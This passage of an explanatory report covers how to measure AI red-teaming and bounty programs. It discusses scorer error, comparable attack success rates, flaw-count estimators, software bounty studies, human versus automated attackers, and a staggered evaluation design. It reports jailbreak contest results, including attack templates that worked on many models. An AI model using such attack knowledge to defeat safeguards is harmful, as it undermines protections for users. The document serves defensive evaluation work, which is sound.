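That error rate badly distorts the count when real successes are rare. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and 300 succeed. The scorer catches 270 of those and wrongly flags 2,910 of the other 9,700, so only 8.5% of the 3,180 successes it reports are real. If a scorer caught the same 270 but flagged only 1% of harmless answers, 74% of its 367 reported successes would be real. A sponsor that uses a simple scorer and skips the human checks recommended for contests could therefore publish a total made up mostly of false positives.

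Attack success rates can also mislead a sponsor who compares models or years. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they measure the same kind of thing and each does so accurately. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that a larger trial would not fix.

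Red-teaming measurements usually differ in the number of tries. An attack that works on 2% of single tries will work at least once in 50 independent tries about 64% of the time. A company that reported the first figure last year and the second this year would seem to have become far less safe, even though its system had not changed. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to specify the attacker's goals, resources and definition of success before they compare rates. A sponsor would therefore set those terms in the program's first year and rerun the old measurement whenever they change.

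### The discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the total number of finds against effort. If testers look for distinct flaws in a product that doesn't change, the curve usually climbs quickly and then flattens as the easy flaws run out. A flat curve suggests that the same testers would find little more by continuing in the same way.

In the later Gray Swan contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the ten-thousandth attempt was about as likely to work as the thousandth. Participants had not run out of ways to succeed, and a longer contest would probably have produced more successes. Developers therefore could not take the end of the contest as a sign that their models had few weaknesses left.

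But the straight lines cannot show how many flaws remained, because they count successful attacks rather than distinct flaws. A model with a single flaw that works on 3% of tries would also produce a straight line until someone fixed it. Participants do seem to have reused attacks. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 turned sharply upward when participants discovered templates that worked on many models. The curves for several other models had steeper stretches between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly for the same reason. Participants also improved with practice, which could have hidden a decline in the number of easy flaws.

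A sponsor should instead plot distinct flaws against hours of testing. It can then estimate how likely the next success is to reveal a new flaw. The standard method, Good–Turing estimation, divides the number of flaws found exactly once by the total number of successes. If staff sort 200 successful reports by flaw and 30 flaws appear only once, the next success has about a 15% chance of revealing a new one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites this method and work that treats software testing as a search for new species.

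The method relies on duplicate reports, and a bounty that pays only the first finder discourages them. Testers who know that a flaw has already been reported will not report it themselves, so too many flaws will seem to have been found only once. Paying a small amount for independent duplicates, as suggested earlier, would make these estimates more reliable.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the number of remaining flaws. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

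Suppose two teams test the clinic assistant independently. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws too, then its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is 100. The formula is:

(first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound.

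The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both teams will find those, the overlap will be large, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose the assistant really has 200 flaws:

| | Total | First team finds | Second team finds | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard flaws | 180 | 24 | 18 | 2.4 |
| All flaws | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

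The totals are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 100. But the real number of unfound flaws is 142, more than three times the number that estimate implies, and nearly all of them are hard to find. Applying the formula separately to easy and hard flaws would give the right answer here, but in practice an overlap of two or three hard flaws is too small to rely on.

Data on web browsers suggest this problem is common. Atefi and colleagues studied thousands of reports on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Independent rediscoveries clustered soon after the first report and became less frequent later. They concluded that people quickly find a limited pool of flaws, while others can stay hidden for a long time. AI systems probably have a similar mix, since some jailbreaks are common knowledge and others take experts weeks to find.

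The formula can also overestimate the total number of flaws. If one team looks for data leaks and the other for biased answers, they will find few of the same flaws even if each finds nearly everything in its own area, so the estimate will be too high. Staff can cause the same error by counting two versions of one jailbreak as different flaws.

Chance also affects the estimate, which would be 150 if the teams had found 8 of the same flaws instead of 12, and 75 if they had found 16. A sponsor should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum when the teams work in similar ways, and should not advertise it as the number of flaws left. A rough minimum is still useful, because a company that has fixed 58 flaws and learns that at least 40 more probably remain has good reason to keep testing.

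### What studies of software bounties found

Researchers have studied ordinary software bounties for much longer than AI programs. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reviews the research and reports that bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than internal spending on security. Whether a bounty is cheaper depends on what in-house testers cost and what they find. When Google raised its rewards, it paid around $11,500 for each extra finding. An in-house engineer who costs $230,000 a year would match that with 20 comparable findings a year that the company would otherwise have missed.

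*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence on the effect of adding participants. It analyzes 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne, where the number of bugs found rose slightly faster than the number of researchers. Programs with twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs, and those with ten times as many researchers found about 12.6 times as many.

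Individual researchers, however, soon ran out of bugs they could find in a given program. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each person's skills and habits. Someone who has already tried everything they know on a product will have much more trouble finding another bug, while a newcomer with different habits may find one quickly. They recommend that sponsors put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who have already done well.

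This advice is reasonable, but the numbers don't prove that recruiting causes discoveries. Well-known companies attract more researchers and may also have more software to attack. Maillart and colleagues did account for popularity and average rewards in a separate analysis of how programs compete. In the simplest version of that analysis, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Some of the reports a sponsor gains by recruiting may therefore be ones that would otherwise have gone to other sponsors.

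They also found that discoveries peaked soon after launch and then declined. A typical program received about 40% as many reports per week when it was ten times as old. A sponsor comparing a program's first month with its twelfth could easily conclude that the product had become safer, when the testers had moved on. Not every program followed this pattern. Reports to Twitter's program, for example, stayed almost constant.

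Atefi and colleagues provide the best comparison of outside and in-house testers. Their data cover 25,358 valid reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outside testers submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports. In both browsers, the vulnerabilities found by the two groups differed significantly in type, component and severity. In Chromium, 79% of the outside reports concerned versions that the public was already using, compared with 50% of the in-house reports.

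The difference suggests that outsiders added to the in-house teams' work rather than just repeating it. In-house teams might still have found the same flaws with more money. Some of the difference may also arise because companies ask their own staff to test unfinished versions that few outsiders look at.

The comparison with attackers is less favorable to bounties. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium vulnerabilities and 18 Firefox ones that attackers had used. In Chromium, 71% of the vulnerabilities attackers used were high severity, compared with 45% of the outside reports. In Firefox, attackers most often used flaws in a component that outsiders rarely reported on. The comparison is weak because there are so few cases, but it is another reason to check paid reports against real incidents and to shift rewards toward the kinds of flaws that testers neglect.

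Almost nobody can measure harm avoided directly, because so few reports concern flaws that attackers are known to have used. In the same data, only about one Chromium report in 700 did. A program that receives 50 reports a year could prevent a serious attack or none, and its sponsor would probably never know which.

Some of these findings should transfer to AI better than others:

| Finding from software | Likely to hold for AI? | Reason |
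|---|---|---|
| New people find new flaws | Yes | In the later Gray Swan contest, several widely effective attacks came from one person each |
| Outsiders and in-house staff find different flaws | Probably | Outsiders bring other languages, professions and uses, though companies' automated testers may narrow the gap |
| Discoveries decline after launch | Partly | Testers still lose interest, but each new model may bring new flaws |
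| Bounties cost less than in-house work | Unknown | AI has changed the cost of testing for both groups |

### Outside, in-house and automated testing of AI

The evidence on outside testers of AI is mostly individual cases. Government testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and experts hired outside Anthropic's bounty program broke safeguards that its participants had not. These cases show that a second group can find what the first missed, but not which group finds more for the same money, because nobody gave both the same time, access and target.

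Researchers have done more work comparing human and automated attackers. The largest study so far, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025), uses data from Crucible, a free site run by the company Dreadnode where people try to break AI systems in set challenges. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with any automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand.

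This gap of about 22 percentage points is probably larger than the effect of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write a program to attack a model may also be better at attacking models by hand, or care more about winning. Mulla and colleagues counted users who combined both methods as automated, and acknowledge that their classification probably labeled some manual work as automated.

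The method for identifying automation also confounds it with persistence. Its first step labeled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure, while persisting made a session look automated. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed 8% of the time and 472 would succeed 99% of the time, even with no difference in skill.

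Persistence is still an advantage of software. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have kept going that long. Successful manual solutions were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is also biased, because nobody bothers to automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes. They suggest having people think of promising attacks and software try the variations. This seems sensible, but the study didn't test it against the alternatives. Users who combined the two solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for automation alone.

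Counting attempts doesn't give a fair comparison either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract both experts and beginners, so the average participant poorly represents a skilled attacker. Software may make thousands of times as many attempts as a person and still be quicker or cheaper. It is better to give each side the same budget and compare how many distinct severe flaws each finds.

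In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios rebuilt from the later Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for people. The attacks targeted GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them.

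The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison was uneven. People in the contest could attack GPT-5.1 only in the second of two main rounds, and they divided their time among many models. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the corresponding stage of its recent commercial models, and its announcement gives no cost per flaw. People had also written the scenarios, and OpenAI cautions that human testers may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

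A sponsor in late 2026 should stop paying people for attacks that software can find. It can run an automated attacker before each round of outside testing and pay only for flaws the software missed. This would also make the program's contribution easier to measure, because every paid report would describe a flaw that the company's own tools had not found.

### The missing controlled study

None of the studies cited here compares similar AI products with and without an outside testing program, and none measures the flaws in one product before and after its program began. The evidence that these programs make AI systems safer is therefore indirect, even when they have uncovered many flaws.

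*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. Feffer, Qian and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same AI attacker then followed each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 attacks in total.

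The instructions alone changed the success rate. Attacks worked more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between, and more often when the instructions were short or long than when they were medium length. Success was also higher with instructions that included examples and lower with those that defined the harm, but these two results are less certain because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts and the researchers did not vary them separately. The attackers were AI models, so people might respond differently. Still, two programs with different instructions could report different success rates for equally safe products.

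OpenAI's retest of old attacks is the nearest thing to a before-and-after result. When OpenAI reran human attacks from the later Gray Swan contest on GPT-5.6, all of them failed except one, which the judge had graded wrongly. But there was no comparison group, and GPT-5.6 differed from earlier models in many ways. OpenAI had trained the model against attacks from GPT-Red and kept the human attacks for testing, so the result is better evidence for automated training than for the contest. New attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios still succeeded less than 4% of the time, and a sponsor that reran only the old attacks would have missed them.

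### An evaluation a funder could run

A government or charity that pays for several programs could produce better evidence by starting them at different times. Suppose it plans to fund outside testing of 12 AI assistants for clinics. It cannot start all of them at once anyway, so it divides them at random into three groups of four:

| Group | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
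|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | Program | Program | Program |
| B | Baseline | Waiting | Program | Program |
| C | Baseline | Waiting | Waiting | Program |

Companies can more easily accept a random order for introducing the program because every product eventually gets it. The products still waiting show what would have happened without the program.

The main result should be the number of severe flaws found by a separate audit team, which the funder should hire to attack all 12 products every quarter. The number of reports cannot be the main result, because a program will always produce more reports than no program. The team should spend the same number of hours on each product, follow the same instructions and not know which products have started the program. If the program works, the team should find fewer severe flaws in the products that have started. The team has to tell the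 companies about any serious flaw it finds, which will make the waiting products somewhat safer too, so the result will show what the program adds to a regular audit.

Suppose the audit team finds an average of six severe flaws per product in the first quarter. By the end of the second, the average is three in group A and five in groups B and C. Groups B and C improved by one flaw per product without the program, perhaps because of a better underlying model, so the program accounts for about two of the three flaws removed per product in group A. At $50,000 per product, the program costs $25,000 for each severe flaw it removes. With only four products in group A, one bad software update could produce a difference this large, so the funder should combine the results from all the quarters and publish the range of uncertainty.

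Two kinds of spillover could spoil the comparison. If several assistants run on the same model, a fix to the model also protects products that haven't yet started the program, which makes the program look less effective than it is. Products that share a model should therefore start the program at the same time. Testers may also leave group A's programs when group B's begin, as happened on HackerOne, so the funder should recruit a separate pool of testers for each group.

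To estimate how many flaws the testers miss, the funder would ask each company to plant known ones in a test copy of its product that contains no real patient data. Suppose a company plants 10 flaws that are easy to find and 10 that are hard, and the testers find nine of the easy ones and three of the hard ones. They also find 30 real flaws, which experts class as 18 easy and 12 hard. Since the testers caught 90% of the easy planted flaws and 30% of the hard ones, the product probably has about 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 easy real flaws and 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 hard ones. The testers therefore probably missed about half of the 60 real flaws.

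The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones, and engineers may plant the kinds of flaw they already think of. Asking outside experts to design some of the flaws would help. Testers who find a planted flaw should earn the normal reward, because they have done the same work. The company must make sure that no planted flaw reaches the product that patients use.

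The programs need to share a severity scale and a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, both set before testing starts. Two experts should grade each flaw without knowing which product or program it came from. If they often disagree, a difference between groups in the number of severe flaws may come from the grading. The funder should decide in advance how large an effect would justify continuing, so that neither it nor the companies can choose a more flattering measure later.

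Finally, the audit team should retest every fix with the original attack and new versions of it, as for individual reports. An attack that fails 50 times in a row could still work on up to about 6% of tries. If the original attack fails but a new version works, the flaw remains, and the funder should not count it as fixed.
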